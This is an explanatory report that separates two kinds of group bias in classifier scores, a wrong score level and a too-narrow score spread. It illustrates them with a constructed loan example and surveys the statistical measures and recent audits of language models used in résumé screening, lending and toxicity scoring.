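# Unequal treatment and stereotypical judgement: two kinds of group bias in classifier scores

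## The two biases and an example that separates them

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. For example, it might sort loan applicants into those who will repay and those who won't, or online comments into toxic and harmless ones. Most classifiers first give each case a score between 0 and 1 that stands for how likely the case is to be positive. A positive case is one that belongs to the class of interest, so for a toxicity classifier, a positive comment is a toxic one. The user then picks a threshold and treats every case that scores at or above it as positive. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 lends to an applicant who scores 0.51 and turns away one who scores 0.49.

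One applicant might complain that a classifier gives members of their group lower scores than equally reliable people in other groups. Another might have no objection to their group's average score, but complain that they weren't judged individually, because everyone in the group got nearly the same score, whether careful or reckless. Both complaints are about group bias, but they describe different faults. A model can have either fault without the other, and a check for one can miss the other completely.

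### Level, spread and the two definitions

Both biases show up in a group's score distribution, which is how often each score from 0 to 1 occurs among the group's members. The level of the distribution is where the scores are centred, usually measured by the mean or median. The spread is how much the scores differ from one another. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

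*Unequal treatment* occurs when a classifier systematically scores one group higher than another, although their members are alike in what the score should measure. Someone who says "It marks people like me down" is complaining about unequal treatment.

*Stereotypical judgement* means giving nearly identical scores to many members of a group who differ in what the score should measure. The scores vary too little to reflect those differences, so a member of the group could complain that the system did not assess them as an individual.

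### The running example

In this example, groups A and B each have 400 people, and "positive" means that a person repays a loan, so a low score hurts the person who gets it. In each group, 100 people have a true probability of 0.2 of being positive, 100 have 0.4, 100 have 0.6 and 100 have 0.8. These probabilities are based on individual evidence, which is the information about a case, apart from group membership, that bears on the right score. A true probability of 0.2 means that of 100 people with the same evidence, about 20 turn out positive.

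The two groups are exactly alike, so any systematic difference between their scores is an error. Each of the four faulty models below scores group A correctly but makes errors on group B.

| Scores given to people whose true probability is: | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, under every model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.224 |
| Group B, shifted model | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.224 |
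| Group B, compressed model | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.022 |
| Group B, shifted and compressed model | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.022 |
| Group B, flat model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The shifted model shows only unequal treatment. It lowers the score of every member of group B by 0.15, which leaves the differences between members unchanged. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to 200 people in group A but only 100 in group B. The 100 people in group B who miss out on loans because of the shift have a true probability of 0.6, but the model gives them 0.45.

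The compressed model shows only stereotypical judgement. Its average score for group B is exactly right, but its errors are +0.27 for the worst risks, +0.09 and −0.09 for the people in the middle, and −0.27 for the best risks. The bias therefore helps some members of the group and hurts others. People who will probably default and people who will probably repay both get scores close to 0.5.

The effect on lending depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, the compressed model approves the same 200 people in group B that a perfect model would, and an auditor who looked only at the bank's decisions would find nothing wrong. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.6, it still lends to 200 people in group A, but to nobody in group B. At 0.3, it lends to 300 people in group A and to all 400 in group B. This is a good reason to audit scores and not just decisions. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring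 Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) make the same case from practice, because many models return scores that users sort by or apply various thresholds to, and the choice of threshold can drastically change the result of a bias test.

The flat model is the extreme case because it ignores everything about the members of group B except their group membership. The compressed model still ranks them in the right order, though their scores differ only slightly. The shifted and compressed model has both faults. It gives the best group B applicant a score of 0.38, which is lower than the score of a group A applicant whose true probability is half as high.

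A real classifier can come close to the pure shifted pattern. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a public service for scoring comments, on 77,000 short template sentences that mention identity groups. Among sentences containing "gay", a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one 98% of the time. But when they paired harmless sentences containing "gay" with toxic sentences from the rest of the set, the toxic one scored higher only 57% of the time. The classifier put the "gay" sentences in nearly perfect order but scored them far too high, which is harmful because a high score can get a comment removed. The template sentences were very simple, and on real comments the same classifier also made more errors in the order within the group.

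### Both biases need a standard of truth

Groups A and B are identical by construction, but real groups often differ. Suppose the members of a third group have true probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. A model that gives them exactly those scores is correct, even though it produces the same distribution as the shifted model does for group B. Likewise, if every member of a group has a true probability of 0.5, the flat model is correct for that group. A distribution of low or tightly clustered scores can therefore suggest bias, but it can't prove it on its own.

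The same caution applies to averages taken after a decision. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a selection process in which quality follows a different bell curve in each group and everyone faces the same cutoff. The average quality of those selected then differs by group "with no bias at all".

Educational testing arrived at a definition close to unequal treatment in the 1960s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts that T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a subgroup if it consistently predicted higher or lower achievement than the subgroup's members went on to show. Under this definition, a gap in average test scores is not enough to make a test biased. Her contemporary Robert Guion, who worked on employment, defined unfair discrimination as unequal chances of being hired for people with equal chances of succeeding in the job. He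 also saw that an employer can observe whether someone succeeds, but nobody can observe their *probability* of success. The true probabilities are given in the running example, but an auditor has to estimate them from outcomes.

Those outcomes can be faulty too. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence that the test was a biased predictor. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they later got. This would suggest a bias in their favor if the grades were fair, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the SAT may be biased and the grades more so. Toxicity labels can also be faulty, and Borkan and colleagues state that their method assumes reliable ones.

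When assessing stereotypical judgement, people can also mistake varied outcomes for varied probabilities. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of an electricity company that puts customers in one risk group because they drive a certain car, live in a certain postal code area and were born between 1981 and 1987. The company predicts that each of them has a 5% chance of leaving with an unpaid debt. The figure is right for the group, and 95% of its members will never miss a payment.

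Giving every member of the group the same 5% score is stereotypical judgement only if individual evidence would show that their risks differ. The score certainly feels like a stereotype to a customer who always pays, but if every member really had a 5% risk, we would still see most of them pay and a few not. If payment records showed that four-fifths of the group had a risk of 1% and the other fifth a risk of 21%, the average would still be 5%, and the single score would be hiding a large difference between people.

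### What the names do and don't mean

This report uses "unequal treatment" and "stereotypical judgement" to name two separate faults, but they are not an established pair of terms, and both have other uses. For example, *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a paper on bias tests for Spanish and Catalan question answering, follows an earlier survey in defining all social bias as unequal treatment between social groups, with stereotyping as one form of it.

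Unequal treatment in scores is also different from the legal term "disparate treatment", which the U.S. Department of Transportation equates with intentional discrimination. Score levels can differ between groups without anyone intending it. This can happen even when the model does not receive the group label as an input, since a postal code or a style of writing can carry much of the same information.

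"Stereotypical" is the term more likely to mislead. In research on language models, a stereotype is usually a link between a group and a trait. *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines stereotypes as socially constructed associations that ascribe fixed characteristics to people because of their group. But such a link can easily produce *unequal treatment* in scores. If a toxicity classifier associates the word "gay" with abuse, the scores of all sentences with that word go up, so their level is wrong even though their spread may be fine.

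The word "stereotype" fits a lack of spread partly because of its origin. It first meant a metal plate for printing pages, and Schneider (2004), in *The Psychology of Stereotyping*, notes that it suggests duplication or sameness. The philosopher Lawrence Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, combines two senses of the word. For him, a stereotype is a false or misleading generalization that ties a group to a trait, and holding one also leads people to overlook individuals and the diversity within the group. Erin Beeghly's 2025 book on the ethics of stereotyping separates the senses more clearly. In the summary by Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, to stereotype a group is to characterize it as a collective, and to stereotype an individual is to judge that person by group membership. Stereotypical judgement in scores is a version of the latter. It requires no particular trait and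 no hostile opinion of the group, since the flat model gives group B the correct average score.

Readers who want to follow the idea into the literature will find it under several names, some of which fit better than others:

- "Algorithmic stereotyping" is the closest. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, use it for similar predictions for every member of a subpopulation that is in fact diverse.
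- Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, write simply of "stereotyping", and model it as a pull on each member's data towards a single exemplar.
- "Homogeneity bias" is the counterpart in generated text. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes language models that write overly uniform accounts of some groups, such as stories about Chinese people that keep bringing in kung fu.
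- "Low subgroup separability", in Borkan and colleagues, means that a model mixes up positive and negative cases within a group. The flat model has this fault. The compressed model doesn't, because it keeps everyone in the right order. The seven example distributions in that work include groups whose scores spread too widely, but no group whose scores are merely too narrow. To confuse matters further, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, uses "subgroup separability" for how well a model can detect which subgroup an image belongs to.

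The paired terms "implicit bias" and "implicit variance" don't exactly match unequal treatment and stereotypical judgement, although they appear to. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study recruiters whose estimates of candidates are skewed against one group, which is an error of level. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) adds an error of precision. The recruiter's estimate is the candidate's true quality plus random noise, and the amount of noise depends on the group. This noise makes a group's estimates spread more widely than the true qualities, whereas stereotypical judgement makes them spread less.

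### A different division of the field

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) divide bias in two along another line. For *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, they went through 415 papers and found that researchers persistently confuse the two types. Type I bias is uneven performance across groups, as when face recognition makes more errors on one group than on another. Type II bias is any dependence of the predictions on the group, as when a bank's system approves one group's loans more often. Only Type I bias requires the true outcomes to measure.

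These types don't correspond to the two biases defined above, as the running example shows. At a threshold of 0.5, the shifted model has both types. It approves 200 people in group A and 100 in group B (Type II), and it approves 70% of the eventual repayers in group A and 40% in group B (Type I). The compressed model has neither, since both groups get the same approvals and the same rate of success. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.6, the compressed model has both types too, because it approves nobody in group B.

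The two biases still don't match Type I and Type II when the scores themselves are used. With a repaid loan counted as 1 and a default as 0, the average squared gap between score and outcome is 0.20 for group A, 0.22 for group B under the shifted model and 0.24 for group B under the compressed one. Both models therefore have Type I bias, and the size of the gap doesn't show which fault caused it. Both also give group B a different score distribution from group A, which is enough for Type II bias, but even a flawless model has Type II bias whenever the groups truly differ. Li and colleagues divide biases by whether the comparison involves the true outcomes. Unequal treatment and stereotypical judgement both involve them, and differ in whether the level or the spread of the scores is wrong.

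## Measuring whether one group is scored higher or lower

An auditor of a real classifier has its scores and perhaps some labels. The auditor must arrange a comparison in which a difference in score level points to an error by the classifier rather than a real difference between the groups, and most of this work comes before any calculation.

### Which cases to compare

Bias measures for text classifiers compare either different cases from different groups or versions of the same case, such as "I like Anna" and "I like Adam". Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) drew this distinction in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, for which they reviewed 146 papers. For measures that compare different cases, it also matters a great deal whether the cases have labels.

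Natural cases with trusted labels are cases the classifier meets in use, such as loans labelled by whether the borrower repaid, or comments labelled by whether careful raters found them toxic. An auditor can compare a group's scores with these labels and catch an error from any source, including one that nobody thought to look for, but the comparison doesn't identify the source. It also depends on the labels being accurate, and they may be missing for cases that matter, since a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

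Without labels, natural cases show whether the groups' scores differ, but not whether the difference is justified. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, point out that a raw gap in résumé scores combines the effect of education and work experience, which an employer may legitimately consider, with the effect of proxies such as name and address. They built 60,800 résumés from US population statistics, so that these features are correlated roughly as they are among real workers, and estimated how much of the gap came from each effect. Across eight models, separating the two effects revealed patterns of discrimination that the overall gap had hidden. This method requires someone to decide which features are legitimate, and Yu and colleagues present their own division as only one plausible choice.

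Matched pairs let an auditor test for bias without labels. The auditor takes one case, changes only a group marker such as the name, and has the classifier score both versions. Both versions should get the same score, so any systematic difference is an error. However, the test measures only the response to the marker. A classifier could be unaffected by names and still give a group lower scores because of the schools its members attended.

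A marker is also not the same thing as the group it signals. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, treats names as a deliberately coarse proxy because a name can signal social class as well as race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several markers for the same group and found that they had different effects on the same models. A result from one marker therefore may not hold for others, and an auditor who tests only names should still use several per group.

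Changing several group markers at once gives a stronger signal but makes it harder to tell what caused the difference. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five language models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides name, honorific and pronouns, the versions also differed in wording, such as describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same adjectives and phrases, the name, honorific and pronouns made a detectable difference in only four of eight tests. In those four, these markers accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

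All these designs can also measure spread, but a matched pair holds merit fixed, so it can't show whether scores follow merit. To test that, the auditor needs base cases that differ in quality.

### Probability or log-odds

The same gap between two scores can be trivial or large depending on where it falls. A move from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes the odds, while a move from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles them, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so the first move is 0.04 in log-odds and the second is 0.70. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025), which works with credit models, converts probabilities to log-odds before measuring bias.

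In the running example, the choice of scale determines whether the shifted model has only an error of level or errors of both level and spread. On the probability scale, the model lowers every group B score by 0.15, and the two groups' scores have the same standard deviation. On the log-odds scale, it lowers scores by 1.56 for people with a true probability of 0.2 but by only 0.61 for people with 0.6, and the standard deviation of group B's scores is about 30% larger than group A's.

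The right scale depends on how the scores are used and distributed. Probabilities suit scores that are used as probabilities, for instance to set an interest rate. Log-odds suit classifiers whose scores cluster near 0 or 1, as they may on a website where very few comments are toxic. Analysts should choose the scale before seeing the gap, because otherwise they can pick whichever scale gives the result they want. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, describe the worst case, in which a firm could reduce the measured bias without changing anyone's rank by stretching the parts of its scale where groups agree and squeezing the parts where they differ.

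The next step is to plot the scores and check whether they cluster at either end of the scale. Suppose a lenient model adds 0.6 to every score that the shifted model gives, in both groups, and caps the result at 1. Group A now gets 0.80, 1, 1 and 1, and group B gets 0.65, 0.85, 1 and 1. The average gap has halved to 0.075, although the model penalizes group B just as it did before, because the cap hides the penalty for the stronger half of group B.

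Converting to log-odds doesn't help with scores of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. Replacing 1 with 0.999 gives log-odds of 6.9, and replacing it with 0.999999 gives 13.8, so an arbitrary choice of cap can largely determine the average. It's better to recover the model's unrounded scores or to pick harder cases. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) picked harder cases for their audit of résumé scoring, *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They gave every test candidate a small weakness, such as one missing secondary skill, so that a group marker could raise the score as well as lower it.

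### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the difference in means. For the shifted model it is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, is the square root of (0.224²/400 + 0.224²/400), or 0.016. A 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.18. With only 10 people per group, the standard error would be 0.10 and the interval would include zero.

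Matched pairs allow a more precise estimate because subtracting one score from the other within each pair cancels out variation in merit. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. In the shifted model, every matched difference is exactly 0.15, so the standard error is zero.

It also helps to divide the mean gap by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives 0.15/0.224 = 0.67 here. If a model shrank the spread of both groups' scores to a tenth and the gap to 0.015, the ratio would still be 0.67, and the gap would affect a ranking of the candidates just as much.

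Opposite errors can cancel out in a mean, so the auditor should also compare the groups at matching quantiles, with the lowest quarter of group A against the lowest quarter of group B, and so on up. In the table below, the shifted model has the same gap in every quarter, while the compressed model has gaps in opposite directions at the two ends.

Two other measures each summarize the comparison in a single number. Both use the cumulative distribution, which is the share of a group that scores at or below each point on the scale. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, which equals the largest difference in acceptance rates that any single threshold could produce. For the shifted model it is 0.25. With 400 people in each group, chance alone would produce a value above roughly 0.10 only 5% of the time.

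The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions. For groups of equal size, it is easy to compute by sorting both sets of scores, pairing them from lowest to highest, and averaging the absolute differences. Becker and colleagues, like Franks and Miroshnikov, use the fact that the distance equals the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the shifted model, 60% of thresholds produce a gap of 25 percentage points and the other 40% produce none, so the average gap is 15 points and the distance is 0.15.

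| Group A compared with group B under: | Shifted | Compressed | Shifted and compressed | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (A − B) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Difference in lowest quarter | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Difference in second quarter | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Difference in third quarter | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Difference in highest quarter | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
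| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The compressed model has no error of level, yet its Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.18, compared with 0.15 for the shifted model, and its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is twice the shifted model's. Both measures respond to *any* difference between the distributions, so an audit that publishes only a distance leaves out the most useful information, which is the kind of bias present.

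The direction of the gap provides some of the missing information. Becker and colleagues split the distance into loss, from thresholds where a group does worse, and gain, from thresholds where it does better. For group B, the shifted model's distance of 0.15 is all loss. The compressed model's 0.18 is 0.09 loss and 0.09 gain, and the shifted and compressed model's 0.21 is 0.18 loss and 0.03 gain. Loss minus gain always equals the difference in means, which is why Becker and colleagues can prove that the distance is never smaller than that difference.

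If the distance clearly exceeds the mean gap, then, the model favors each group at some thresholds. The reverse inference fails. Scores of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.11 for group B would give a distance and a mean gap of 0.42 each, because they all lie below group A's, but they are badly bunched too. (A variant called Wasserstein-2, which squares the differences, separates level from spread more cleanly.)

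Becker and colleagues also offer a standardized distance that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It averages the acceptance gap over thresholds drawn from the scores people received, instead of weighting all thresholds equally, so only the ranking of scores matters. Switching to this measure can change where the gap between groups looks larger. They trained a logistic regression on a dataset of 32,561 people to predict who earns over $50,000. The ordinary distance between men and women was 0.161 among people who earned that much and 0.118 among those who didn't. The standardized distance was 0.107 among the first group and 0.164 among the second, because most people in the second group had low scores and the standardized measure gives more weight to score ranges that contain more people.

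The standardized distance is 0.125 for the shifted model and 0.25 for the compressed one, so it doesn't distinguish the two biases either. It also doesn't measure how narrow a group's scores are. If the compressed model gave group B scores of 0.42, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.58 instead, the distance would still be 0.25, because all 800 people would be in the same order.

Some evidence suggests that the usual measures also do badly at predicting who gets selected. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) had ten language models score candidates and then picked the top few. In résumé screening, the difference in means had a correlation of 0.13 with the resulting gap in selection rates, and the Wasserstein-1 distance had a correlation of −0.09. In essay grading, the same correlations were 0.89 and 0.86. They suspect the résumé correlations were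 weak because the scores were heavily skewed with extreme outliers.

They recommend the rank-biserial correlation instead. Across all pairs of one person from group A and one from group B, it is the share in which A's member scores higher minus the share in which B's does. Its correlation with the selection gaps was 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays.

The rank-biserial correlation is 0.25 for the shifted model and 0 for the compressed one, which makes it a reasonable measure of level. But it doesn't always predict which group gets more loans. Suppose the bank can afford only 200 loans and gives them to the highest scorers among all 800 people. Each group gets 100 loans under the shifted model, while group A gets all 200 under the compressed one. An auditor who knows the quota should simulate the selection instead.

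### When the groups really differ

All of these measures compare raw scores, so they can mislead when the groups' base rates (their shares of positive cases) differ. Suppose that 10% of comments mentioning one group are toxic and 30% of those mentioning another are, and that a classifier gives every toxic comment 0.9 and every harmless one 0.1. The average scores are 0.18 and 0.34, a gap of 0.16. This is slightly larger than the shifted model's gap, even though this classifier separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly and scores both groups the same way.

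The solution is to compare the groups' scores within each true class, so that toxic comments are compared with toxic ones and harmless comments with harmless ones. In this example, both gaps are then zero. Matched pairs also solve the problem, because each case serves as its own comparison.

Comparing within classes works perfectly in this example because the label determines what the score should be. It works less well when the outcome is partly luck, as it is with loans. The third group from earlier has correct scores of 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. Among people who repay, the average score is 0.60 in group A and 0.49 in the third group. Among people who default, the averages are 0.40 and 0.27. These gaps of 0.11 and 0.13 remain even though every score is correct, because the people who repay in group A include more who were always likely to, and the outcome doesn't record how likely each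 person was to repay.

For outcomes like these, the auditor should also subtract each group's rate of positive outcomes from its average score. The third group gets 0.35 − 0.35 = 0, and group B under the shifted model gets 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, both of which are correct. This check tests only the average level of the scores, so the compressed model passes it.

The best-known real example has the same ambiguity. Becker and colleagues analyzed 7,214 people scored by COMPAS, an American tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They reversed the score so that a higher score meant lower risk, and compared Black and white defendants who had the same outcome. Averaged over thresholds, Black defendants were 16 percentage points less likely to pass among those who didn't reoffend, and 15 points less likely among those who did. Yet defendants with the same score reoffended at similar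 rates in both groups. The average difference was 0.034, which could easily be due to chance. Correct scores can produce this combination when base rates differ, as they do for the third group, so the gaps within classes don't settle the question on their own.

### Gaps, noise and findings of nothing

A Wasserstein distance can't be negative, so two random halves of a single group will almost always have some distance between them. Becker and colleagues use a permutation test to account for this. They shuffle the group labels at random many times, recompute the distance each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. With matched pairs, the auditor swaps labels only within each pair.

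Comparing many groups inflates the measured gap further. If eight groups differ only by chance, the expected gap between the highest and lowest average score is about two and a half times what it would be with two groups. *AgentFairBench* warns that auditors must correct for the number of groups before they interpret such a gap as bias.

Scores for different versions of the same document aren't independent evidence either. Scoring twenty résumés in thirty versions each produces 600 scores, but only twenty independent résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 job postings and treated the posting, not the pair, as the unit when calculating margins of error.

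Language models add another source of noise because the same prompt can get different answers. The auditor should rerun unchanged cases and measure how much the scores change. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of 17 models in 24 configurations. They described the same patient under eight combinations of race and sex, used the same random seed for each comparison, and asked the models to rate the severity of the pain from 0 to 10. Every gap was demonstrably smaller than one point, and on the 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 gaps were smaller than a quarter of a point.

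This is much stronger than a failure to find a gap, because it limits how large a gap could be. They also found no difference for strong painkillers, but there the first of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planted disparities of known size in their own data to test whether their analysis would find them. In rankings of medical cases, it estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48. It estimated a planted gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. They also found a common mistake in their own work. Rewording the instructions seemed to change the gap between Black and white applicants by 0.32 rating points, but that part of the test had used different applications for the two groups. When both groups shared the same applications, the effect was 0.01.

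An average difference near zero can also result from real effects that cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés, varying only the applicant's name. Average sentiment differed between groups by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The evaluative wording changed with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases, but didn't consistently favor one group. This isn't unequal treatment as defined here, but it is still a concern for applicants. An auditor can detect it by comparing the largest differences within pairs with the differences between reruns.

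### Audits of résumé scoring in 2026

When the name is the only marker, recent models show small gaps, and these no longer favor white names. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to call a candidate back. Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended calling back only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. Every model from 2024 or later had either no significant gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black names.

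Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and triage. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. There may be a slight preference for Black names in hiring, but it is close to the limit of what the audit could detect.

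Removing the name from a résumé doesn't remove every sign of the applicant's group, and two audits examined the signs that remain. In one, Tan and colleagues wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, then created versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnicities and two genders. Eighteen models scored the resulting 4,100 résumés, including the originals, from 1 to 100. For each group, they counted the share of jobs in which it reached the top score. All versions for a job were equally qualified, so every group should have reached the top score for every job.

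The groups reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs on average. The gap between the best and worst group was much smaller, at 6 to 7 percentage points. With eight groups, some gap between the highest and lowest would appear by chance. The models ranked the groups in largely the same order, which is better evidence of a real difference. Chinese and Caucasian candidates tended to rank above Indian and Malay candidates, and men ranked above women within each ethnicity.

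Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked a similar question about jobs in Sydney, but gave every candidate the same line about languages. They wrote 20 résumés in 31 versions each, 620 in all, with signals of five backgrounds that ranged from explicit to faint. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 76% of the time, but any common effect of a minority background on the scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

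Chen and Xiao interpret this result cautiously because the models gave the candidates similar scores and most models shortlisted everybody, which leaves almost no variation in which a gap could appear. A bound of 0.13 points is much less impressive if good and bad candidates are one point apart than if they are 40 points apart. A bound on a *common* effect also does not rule out effects that differ between groups or models and cancel out.

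Chen and Xiao found that paired comparisons can also mislead. When they forced the models to choose between two candidates, the minority versions of a résumé were selected at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo version. An American employer would have to worry about any ratio under 0.8. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first, and when ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

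The two audits' findings may be compatible. Suppose a model gives one group one point less than the others in 7 jobs out of 100, and the same score in the rest. The mean gap is 0.07 points, well inside Chen and Xiao's bound. If the group would otherwise have tied for first place in each of those 7 jobs, its top-score rate falls by 7 percentage points, about the disparity Tan and colleagues report. The studies also differ in country, models and treatment of languages, so this example doesn't fully reconcile them. But it does show why an audit should report both the gap in points and its effect on selection.

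The last audit checks whether the models can recognize a better candidate at all, which the other audits assume. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which one candidate had every qualification of the other plus one to three more, and pairs in which the candidates were equally qualified. On equal pairs with explicit signs of race and gender, the nine models wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time and other groups 24% of the time on average. GPT-5's rates were close to even when it had to choose a candidate. Because the models chose between candidates instead of scoring them, these results show the direction of a bias in level but not its size in points.

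An audit that uses only equal candidates can't show whether a model would choose a better candidate over a worse one. On résumés adapted from real ones, Llama 3.3 70B chose neither candidate in 98% of equal pairs, which looks like near-perfect fairness, but it also chose neither in 57% of the pairs where one candidate was plainly better.

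## Measuring whether members of a group are scored alike

An auditor can use four measurements to find out whether a classifier tells the members of a group apart when their cases differ in merit. The spread ratio and the share of scores in a narrow band need only the scores. The slope needs scores and individual evidence, and the AUC needs scores and outcomes.

### Four measurements

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the group's scores divided by that of a comparison group's scores. For group B it is 0.022/0.224 = 0.1 under the compressed model, 0 under the flat model and 1 under the shifted model. Some studies instead compare variances, which are squared standard deviations, so the compressed model's ratio becomes 0.01.

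Levene's test checks whether chance could explain a difference in spread. The auditor replaces each score with its distance from the group's mean and compares the average distances in the two groups. The Brown–Forsythe version uses distance from the median, which makes it more reliable for skewed scores. In group A, the distances from the median of 0.5 are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and they average 0.20. In group B under the compressed model, the average is 0.02. The difference of 0.18 has a standard error of 0.005, so it is 36 standard errors from zero. The flat model's difference is 40 standard errors from zero.

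A few extreme scores can hide bunching from both the ratio and the test. Suppose a model gives 380 of group B's 400 members a score of 0.5, 10 a score of 0 and 10 a score of 1. Group B's standard deviation is then 0.112, half of group A's, although 95% of its members have the same score. The auditor should therefore also report the largest share of the group that fits into any band of a fixed, narrow width, such as 0.1. That share is 25% for group A, 95% for group B in this example, and 100% for group B under both the compressed and the flat model. The auditor should set the width in advance, so that score differences within a band are too small to matter to whoever uses the scores.

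Scores can also be well spread out but unrelated to the people being scored. If a model gave the members of group B scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at random, with 100 people receiving each score, the spread ratio would be 1 and the fullest band would hold 25% of the group, as in group A.

The slope of score on individual evidence measures how much scores change, on average, for each unit of evidence about a person. In the running example, the true probability sums up that evidence. It rises by 0.6 across the full range of risks, and group A's scores rise by the same amount, so the slope is 1. Under the compressed model, group B's scores rise only from 0.47 to 0.53, so the slope is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. The slope is 0 under the flat model and about 0 with random scores. In general, the slope equals the correlation between score and evidence multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of the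 scores to that of the evidence, so it falls when scores bunch together or follow the evidence less closely.

In a real audit, a qualification such as years of experience can stand in for the true probability, and the auditor can compare its slope between groups. The usual tool is a regression with an interaction term:

score = a + b × evidence + c × group + d × (evidence × group)

Here "group" is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. For the compressed model, a is 0, b is 1, c is 0.45 and d is −0.9. The most important number is d, the difference between the two slopes. c is the gap between the groups at a true probability of 0, which nobody in the data has, though it's easy to misread as a bonus of 0.45 for everyone in group B. If the auditor measures evidence from its average of 0.5 instead, c becomes 0 and d stays at −0.9.

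The AUC within a group is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. In each group, the expected outcome is that 200 people repay and 200 default, which makes 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of a repayer and a defaulter. For group A, they work out as follows:

| True probability | Repayers | Defaulters | Defaulters with a lower score | Defaulters with the same score | Pairs won, ties counting half |
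|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 × 40 = 800 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 × 110 = 4,400 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 40 | 60 × 160 = 9,600 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 20 | 80 × 190 = 15,200 |

The repayers win 30,000 of the 40,000 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. No model could do better on this evidence, because some good risks default and some bad risks repay. The compressed model puts the members of group B in the same order, so the table and the AUC don't change. Under the flat model every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 20,000/40,000 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

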